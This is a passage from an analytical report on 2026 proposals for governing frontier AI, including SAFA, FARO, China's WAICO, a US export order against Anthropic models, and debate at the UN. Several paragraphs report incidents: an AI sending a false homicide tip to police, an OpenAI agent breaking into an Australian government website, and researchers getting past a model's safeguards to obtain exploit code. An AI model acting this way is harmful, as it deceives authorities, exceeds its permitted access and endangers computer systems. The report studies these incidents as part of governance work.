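Hassabis has long argued for joint development modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In early 2025 he described three bodies: an international research project working on the most advanced AI, an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body representing many countries to decide how to use the results. Altman's version of the "Demis plan" includes only the first of these.

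Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a stricter version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it, share its benefits fairly, and enforce a ban on all other advanced projects, while companies could keep building narrow systems. The authors did not try to show that governments would agree to this or explain how member states would enforce the ban.

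An example shows why a single developer might be safer. Two equally good laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. Each can test its model for six months or skip the tests. Skipping them leaves a 10% risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize, and testing cuts that risk to 2%, but a laboratory that tests while its rival does not will lose the race. If both test, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49. If only one tests, it gets nothing and the other expects 90. If both skip, each expects 45. Each laboratory expects more by skipping whatever its rival does, so both skip, even though both would be better off if they both tested. If they merge, the combined laboratory expects 98 with testing and 90 without, so it runs the tests.

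Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, adding competitors usually increases the danger, which supports a merger. They also found that competitors who know more about one another's progress may take bigger risks, because a team that learns it is just behind has more reason to cut corners. OpenAI's plan to measure and report progress in automated research could have this effect.

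A merger works only if no competitors remain outside it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, they would still face Chinese laboratories a few months behind, as well as Meta and xAI. MAGIC solves this with a worldwide ban, but enforcing the ban would require inspectors in every country with large data centres. A joint project would therefore need an agency much like the one in Altman's first endgame, and Hassabis's three-part version includes one.

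The greater difficulty is that a single builder would concentrate power. Today a customer or government that distrusts one laboratory can use another, and researchers at one company can expose faults in a competitor's model. With only one builder, an error in its safety methods would affect everyone, and a small group that gained control of it would have no rival. Technically, this is the same position as Altman's "terrible" third endgame, in which one organisation has the best AI and nobody can catch up. The two would differ only in ownership and voting. OpenAI itself has written that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic structure of society.

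CERN is a reassuring but limited precedent for a joint AI project. Each of its member states has one vote, it does no military work, and it publishes its results. It has no monopoly, and for decades it competed with American laboratories. A joint AI project could copy the voting, but it could hardly publish the weights of a dangerous model, and its member governments would want to know how the model could help their armed forces.

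### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

Hassabis made a more modest proposal in July 2026. He called for an American-led, industry-funded standards body for frontier AI rather than a new federal agency. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

Altman and Amodei had published plans of their own within the previous few weeks. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three wanted independent testing of frontier models before release, and one American-led body to set standards, certify developers and restrict access to models that were too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, like the aviation regulator, while OpenAI's June blueprint would deny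 CAISI that power.

On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with the industry's help. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the design choices then being made would decide whether such a body could work. But talks on a public-private version stalled, and the companies decided to go ahead alone. By September, Lehane was promising industry standards "with or without government support".

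OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The fullest account of its tasks is *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. SAFA would promote outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the laboratories' existing voluntary promises into detailed standards. The founders had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave testing to CAISI, which does it now.

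They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan to run it. He was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His appointment could help a private body work with an administration that dislikes regulation, but it would do less to persuade foreigners or smaller companies that the body was independent.

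Google has also proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) describe in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*. The industry would fund FARO and the government would supervise it. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that it met the requirements, and the government would have no general power to refuse. Established audit firms would visit once a year and at first check mainly whether the company had followed its own procedures, so a company with weak procedures could pass by following them. Unlike SAFA, FARO would have a government supervisor, but Google's plan relies more on a developer's own word than Hassabis's July proposal for outside tests does.

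| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would test models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | US government, through CAISI | CAISI | No |
| Hassabis's plan, July 2026 | American-led body funded by industry | Independent outsiders | Could restrict access to dangerous models |
| Google's FARO | Industry-funded body under government supervision | Developers certify themselves, with yearly audits | No general power |
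| OpenAI's international standards, September 2026 | CAISI with other countries' institutes | Each country decides | No |
| SAFA | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Undecided between SAFA and CAISI | None announced |

SAFA would have FINRA's private funding but not its compulsory membership or public supervisor, which weakens the popular comparison between them. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a broker it expels loses that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A laboratory that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave. The founders might use contracts to discourage leaving, for example if Google refused to rent computers to companies that failed SAFA's standards, but then one competitor would be enforcing the rules against another.

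On 29 September, four days after the first reports of SAFA's name, the White House produced its own voluntary scheme. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee of the board, AP reported. Its backers call it "morally binding", but it contains no means of enforcement. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe it as Trump's blessing for the companies to regulate themselves, and perhaps each other, outside formal government monitoring. The accord may still give SAFA some influence, because companies that have promised to hire an auditor will need someone to decide who is qualified.

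The government soon wanted more than a promise. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had just created, responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". But Infobae reports that the Force has ruled out proposing new laws, so it would have to rely on existing powers or on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

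### How foreign governments and companies would be heard

OpenAI's September plan gives other countries more say than the other proposals do. Their institutes would help write the standards, and their governments could decline to adopt them. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a common technical language that would let national institutes trust one another's work, so a developer tested in Tokyo might not have to repeat the test in Washington. This would spare regulators work and give a good Japanese institute real influence.

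But influence would depend on having an institute. OpenAI's list includes only one African country, Kenya, and no Latin American countries. The plan has no voting rule for when the institutes disagree. CAISI answers to the US Commerce Department, which in June cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models. Countries without an institute could read the standards and object publicly, but would have no formal way to change them.

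China was a possible member of Lehane's global body in May but was absent from the ten institutes in September. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes cooperation among the institutes of "democracies and like-minded nations". OpenAI may expect China to join later through talks between governments. If so, Chinese officials would face finished standards, written with help from companies that refuse to serve Chinese customers.

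SAFA's founders are all American, and reports of its plans mention auditors and the American government but no seats for foreign governments or companies. Yet if American hospitals, insurers or public agencies began to buy only certified models, a French or Canadian developer would have to meet SAFA's standards to sell to them. Foreign stockbrokers must similarly meet FINRA's standards to do business in the United States, but they can complain about FINRA to a public agency. SAFA's founders could address much of this concern by reserving board seats for foreign institutes and for companies outside the founding group before SAFA adopts its first standard.

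### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Meta and Nvidia oppose SAFA, arguing that it would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, compared the project to a cartel, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

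A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict what they sell, and laboratories that agreed on a maximum capability for their models would be doing something similar. They might have an excellent reason, but customers would still face less competition, and the founding laboratories' profits might rise.

The critics have interests too. Nvidia sells chips that developers would need less urgently in a slowdown. Meta has been trying to catch up with the three founders and rejects any review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. He would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials could then spot a danger earlier than they would with a test just before release, but Meta does not propose giving them the power to act on it.

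Lehane, replying on OpenAI's behalf, wants mandatory rules only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, which would exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He also argues that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules today, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. OpenAI has endorsed several state laws that would bind it, including some it had earlier declined to support.

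The first reply is convincing for a university group but less so for a serious challenger, because a capability threshold exempts a small company only until it approaches the frontier, which is when it starts to threaten the leaders. The second reply is stronger for the law that OpenAI wants from Congress than for SAFA, which would be another private body under the founders' control.

A rule can improve safety and still keep competitors out, so the two effects need separate estimates. Suppose testing a frontier model costs $20 million. That adds 1% to the costs of a leader that spends $2 billion on its model, and 10% to the costs of a challenger that gets similar results for $200 million. Suppose also that an untested model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $100 million, and that testing halves this expected loss. Each test then prevents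 $50 million of expected damage for $20 million. Testing both models is therefore worth the cost to society, even though the challenger's burden is ten times as heavy relative to its spending.

Splitting the $40 million between the two companies in proportion to their spending would lower the barrier. The leader would pay about $36.4 million and the challenger $3.6 million, or 1.8% of each company's spending, for the same tests. FINRA already charges larger firms more. If a founder supported testing but opposed such a scale, critics would have good evidence that it wanted to keep the barrier as well as improve safety.

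Besides fees, SAFA's plan to turn existing promises into standards would be a barrier because it would favor the companies that made those promises, which have already built the monitoring and hired the staff. Their methods may also be the best available. An outsider could test this by checking whether the standards require a result, such as catching a certain share of attempted cyberattacks, or a particular method that the founders use.

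The hardest case is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta, Nvidia and Cohere publish some of their models this way, as do most Chinese laboratories. OpenAI could easily meet a standard that requires developers to monitor every use, because customers reach its best models through its own servers, but a company whose model runs on other people's computers could not. Lehane says safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Yet this lack of control is dangerous in a model that can carry out cyberattacks, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed, and a sliding scale of fees would not remove the danger. Any rule strict enough to keep such a model from spreading would also shut out companies whose business depends on giving models away.

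## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

SAFA and the other American schemes give most countries little or no part in writing the rules, and China has built its own proposal around that complaint. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. Two of them explain much of what followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors standard-setting in China. The first is that governments should respect each other's sovereignty over how they use AI. The second is that countries should develop AI as a global public good under the UN framework so that poorer ones can catch up. The initiative also opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI.

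Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published a plan for American dominance in AI. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* quotes Chinese officials calling the body a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, which would remain the "main channel" for governing AI. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

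The conference released its own plan the same day, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Watch, 2025). The subjects of its thirteen points include data centres and networks, open-source AI, technical standards and safety testing. The plan calls for governments and companies to cooperate on all of these but gives nobody the power to check whether they do.

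### From proposal to treaty

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech. The atomic agency Eisenhower proposed took nearly three years to get from speech to signing, but its founders had to agree on what inspectors could do.

Envoys from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their signatures on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Russia are the largest after China. The Business Times' *Waico*, a commentary from Singapore, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. India is not on SESEC's list either. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that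 the members have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China and Russia account for much of both.

By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) says a Foreign Ministry spokesman described the organisation as still being set up. A Russian report from Клерк.ру, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect. It gives the same date for the Russian government decree accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia.

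WAICO's permanent seat is Shanghai. According to SESEC, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups, and can admit only states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Companies and campaign groups would therefore have no formal place, whereas SAFA's founders are all companies.

Much else is undecided or missing from public descriptions of the agreement. SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Neither SESEC nor the official statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), gives a voting rule, budget, cost-sharing formula or staff size. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, also wrote in August that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it, in the institute's *China’s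 World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

The missing voting rule makes it hard to judge how much power China would have. With equal votes, China would hold one of 38 votes, or 2.6%. If votes followed contributions and China paid 60% of the budget, it could decide ordinary questions alone, as the United States could in the first Intelsat. If the Council decided by consensus, every member would have a veto, so China could block any safety standard it disliked.

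WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), although its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and one of its tasks is to support UN programmes. Its independence is a change from the 2023 initiative, which referred to developing AI under the UN framework. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. His approval helps China present the organisation as global but gives the UN no authority over it.

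### What members would get

China describes WAICO mainly as a way to help developing countries. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called it a response to the global South's wish to close the digital divide. SESEC lists training, shared research and a service that matches countries' needs with suppliers. For example, the service might introduce a hospital network in Zambia to a company that makes software for reading X-rays. Since most members have limited technology of their own, many of the suppliers would probably be Chinese.

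InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. If China divided them equally among the other 37 members, each would get about 135. Xi also promised to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Blablová adds that China will set up regional cooperation centres and an AI system for severe-weather warnings.

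Many Chinese laboratories already publish their models' weights, so a government can download and adapt a capable model without joining the organization. Running a large model requires advanced chips, though, and China has few to spare. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Chinese plan for cooperation on computing, among other areas. But none of Xi's reported offers includes a fixed amount of computing capacity. A government without its own capacity would have to rent it, perhaps from a Chinese cloud company.

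Members would also gain a voice in an organisation devoted to AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. His enthusiasm is understandable, because OpenAI's list of ten national institutes includes none from Central Asia. WAICO's priorities also match what governments say they want. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first in these submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

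A country that stays outside WAICO loses little at present. Xi offered the training to developing countries in general, and anyone can download the models. Members can also work with the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, a few weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya belongs to WAICO and has one of the ten institutes on OpenAI's list. Such countries can use WAICO as a second source of technology and influence without choosing between Washington and Beijing, as long as neither penalises them for using both.

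### Would anyone inspect Chinese developers?

WAICO's stated aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but judging by the published descriptions, it would not inspect developers in China or elsewhere. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither this list nor SESEC's summary includes a power to enter a laboratory, examine an unreleased model or penalise a developer.

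The rule would apply equally to every member, but China would benefit most from the absence of inspections. It is the only member whose laboratories come close to the frontier, so it would be the main subject of any inspection. Inspections would also be hard to add later, because the Chinese government could object to foreign visits by citing the principle of national sovereignty in the 2023 initiative.

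Chinese officials check Chinese models. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to assess the security of many generative AI services and register them before offering them to the public in China. The checks cover political content as well as safety. But the rules do not apply to services offered only abroad, and a health ministry in Laos has no right to see what the officials found.

The ministry could test a model itself if the developer had published the weights. Few WAICO members can currently run tests like the British and American ones on Kimi K3, but joint training and shared computers might change that. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into breaking their own rules than comparable Western ones, and thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. Her suggestion is realistic because it requires no right to enter laboratories,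 but it would miss dangers that arise inside them, such as a model that attacks outside computers during training.

Xi also called for people to keep AI under control. Reports of his speech don't mention a level of capability at which developers would have to stop, or who would decide when they had reached it.

### The case that it serves shared interests

China's case treats unequal access to AI as a danger, whereas most American plans aim to prevent a powerful model from causing a catastrophe. Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice" if a few countries kept AI's benefits to themselves, and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In a country with too few doctors, lack of access to medical AI could cause more deaths in the next few years than a rogue model would. That does not make a catastrophe less likely, but it explains why a government might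 put training ahead of inspection.

Chinese scholars make a similar case about representation. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the introduction to a podcast from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits WAICO with strengthening the voice of the global South. RCC hopes WAICO will balance the interests of advanced countries with those of countries still building their digital capacity. CISS and RCC both have ties to founding members, but Guterres, who represents neither China nor the United States, has also argued that every nation needs "a seat at the table".

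China has invited its rivals too. In October 2026 it asked the European Commission to join, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels news service Rapporteur. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States in November. These invitations are weak evidence of China's intentions, because a government seeking dominance could also issue them if it expected a refusal. An offer to let the other members choose the Secretariat's head, or examine Chinese models before release, would be far stronger evidence.

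Publishing weights is more convincing, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. By contrast, the US Commerce Department was able to cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June. Blablová suggests that such changes in American policy make China look like the steadier partner. But Chinese companies decide whether to publish their next models, and no WAICO commitment announced so far requires them to do so.

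### The case that it extends Chinese influence

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression campaign group, argues that WAICO can change how countries govern AI without issuing binding rules. It can bring officials together, train them, coordinate research and set technical standards until Chinese practice becomes the norm. Members could then promote that practice in the UN and other more influential bodies. Caster fears that the practice they promote will include state control of information. Some members, such as Iran and Belarus, controlled information tightly long before WAICO existed, so new censorship there would not prove Chinese influence. New censorship in Brazil, Kenya or Serbia would be better evidence. Caster also describes China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective so far.

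Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread through technology more than through documents. Suppose a tax office adapts its records and trains its staff for a free Chinese model. Another company later offers a system worth $1 million a year more, but switching would cost $4 million. Both systems would be out of date by the time the office recovered that cost, four years later, so it stays with the Chinese one even though nobody forces it to. WAICO's work on compatibility could make switching easier. If common standards cut the cost to $1 million, the office would recover it in a year. But standards that worked well only with Chinese products would make switching more expensive.

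Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, thinks China's commercial strategy is to make open-weight systems the world's default, which would take customers from American companies and force their prices down. But a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can copy, and Chinese laboratories earn little from their successful models. Free copying also limits China's control over users, who can pay anyone to run or improve the model. China would have more power over countries that also depended on its chips, cloud services and engineers.

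China would have further advantages as host. It could decide who gets a visa, local companies could easily meet visiting officials, and the Secretariat would probably recruit many of its staff locally. The United States has long had the same advantages as host of the UN, and in 2025 it refused visas to the Palestinian president and his officials before a General Assembly meeting. China also initiated WAICO and is the depositary of its agreement, though a depositary's work is mostly clerical.

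Blablová thinks WAICO may also give China a lasting group of governments that back its positions at the UN. But she doubts that the organisation will add much, since it seems to her to bring together projects that China already runs with individual countries. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and power stations abroad, and leaves open whether members will have real choices or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. SESEC works for European standards bodies, which compete with Chinese ones, but the question is fair. Members' votes on the first few standards should help to answer it.

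### China's objection to exclusive clubs

In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and preventing the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, replied that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Xi had similarly objected in July to stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'.

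WAICO's membership is more open than that of the American groups. According to SESEC, any state may join, including those that criticise China. But WAICO will almost certainly exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Pax Silica accommodated Taiwan by having it endorse the group's principles in a separate statement.

China's own markets and exports are less open. The 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", which keeps out foreign companies unwilling to censor their models. A Chinese laboratory can therefore offer its model to the public in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian laboratory can in China.

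China also restricts exports for reasons of national security. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The ministry would decide licence applications case by case when the buyer made advanced chips or developed AI with possible military uses. The United States uses a similar method to control foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. A month later, China suspended the new rules for one year as part of a truce with Washington, but left older licensing requirements in place.

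Chinese officials can reply that the United States began restricting advanced chips in 2022 and that China responded with similar controls. This explains the timing of the Chinese controls, but it weakens Xi's objection to stretching the concept of national security, because China claimed the same power to decide which foreign companies could make advanced chips. The published descriptions of WAICO contain no mention of exempting its members from these controls.

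## The American refusal of global oversight in 2026 and the answers to it

WAICO and most of the American proposals depend on founding an organisation, but a leading country can exercise power over AI abroad without one. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent an AI company a letter that determined who in the world could use two of its models. In September the US government told the United Nations that it would not accept a global regulator.

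### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

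The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they were lawful permanent residents. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

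Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

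If the danger was serious, restricting the model by nationality was an odd way to limit it. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users this way, a criminal in Ohio would have kept access to the model while a hospital in Toronto lost it. The best defence of the order is that export law was the quickest tool available and that it led in practice to a general recall, though Lutnick's letter did not ask for one.

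Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legality is doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for something it supplies. The department cited a regulation concerning military intelligence in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered the citizens of every foreign country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user gets answers but never sees the weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

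The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay cites a precedent against this argument. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a ruling was no longer urgent, and the government could still use the same method on another model.

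### How the government relaxed it, and what it gained

The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

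By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the American government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious misuse, and a large amount of computing capacity for official tests. Lutnick wrote that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. They also report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved.

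American officials had therefore gained early access to one leading developer's models and influence over another's launch without a new statute or treaty. An international inspectorate would want much the same, but the promises were made only to the US government.

### What allies lost

The order treated Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy like any other foreign country, even though they share intelligence with Washington, as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) notes. infoLibre's *Inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Spanish commentary, reports that Anthropic gave 15 foreign governments, including Spain's, access to Mythos on 2 June, and that they lost it within two weeks. This may overstate the loss. Mythos 5 was only three days old at the time, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so the governments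 may have kept an earlier version.

American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back, although Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, so for a time an approved American organisation could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems while a Spanish ministry could not.

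An 18-day outage does little damage by itself. A foreign hospital that expected one every ten years would be without the model about 0.5% of the time and could keep a weaker one in reserve. But a cut-off is most likely when Washington is angry or alarmed, so a government negotiating over tariffs has to consider that its own hospitals and banks could lose a service the same evening. That fear gives Washington influence even if it never sends another letter.

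Some members of the US House of Representatives also objected, telling Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The European Commission's complaint was narrower. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and he thereby accepted that Washington may take them.

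### The exchange at the United Nations

American opposition to a global regulator predated 2026. The United States objected in September 2025 when the UN launched an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. President Trump restated the refusal at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all", said that the United States led China "by a lot", and said that the government would monitor the technology and use existing law-enforcement powers where necessary. His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes both men.

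At the Security Council meeting, which France had convened, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for the global oversight that Kratsios was refusing. "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," Amodei said, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Altman said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better means of verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

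Nearly any developer could endorse the principle that nobody should dominate, so it is weak evidence of either man's intentions. Both had recently proposed American-led schemes. Amodei's four requests are stronger evidence, because verification would subject his own company to outside checks.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, questioned the companies' account. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him telling the Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies made. He asked governments for binding international rules. Bengio is right that a company can slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so for a time, but their pauses did not stop their competitors.

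### The case for leaving AI to national governments

Kratsios argued mainly that each country's government should be responsible for its own AI rules. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he advised other governments to do the same for their own people. Voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly, but not a global regulator. Many of the governments that would choose the regulator's leaders were never freely elected, and some would welcome rules that helped them control the information their citizens get from AI.

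Kratsios also told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". Few countries have people who can test a frontier model. If a world body without that expertise set a bad rule, the mistake would apply everywhere, whereas governments with separate rules can compare results and copy what works. A bad international rule is also hard to repeal, as members of the non-proliferation treaty have found.

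In February, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) had endorsed Vice President Vance's effort to turn the discussion of AI from safety to opportunity. A regulator that people blame for disasters but never for delayed medicines will probably be too cautious. On this view, the United States is not seeking hegemony, because it does not ask other countries to obey an American regulator and is free to decide what to sell them.

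The argument is strong when the harm from AI stays within one country, as when a company uses biased software to screen job applicants, but much weaker when the harm crosses borders. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public. Australian voters cannot remove the officials who supervise OpenAI, and no Australian law would get the country's inspectors into the company's laboratory.

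The American government's own conduct weakens the appeal to elected legislatures. Congress did not vote on the order of 12 June, and Lutnick neither published nor explained it. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Trump has argued that the country needs no new laws specific to AI. Foreign governments also cannot learn to understand AI, as Kratsios recommends, if Washington can cut off their access to the best models.

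The administration rejects a body that could make rules for American developers, but it still accepts arrangements whose terms it can set or that it can leave. In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). At the February summit the United States also signed an AI partnership with India and offered developing countries finance for AI infrastructure, as Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports.

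### The call by 20 countries

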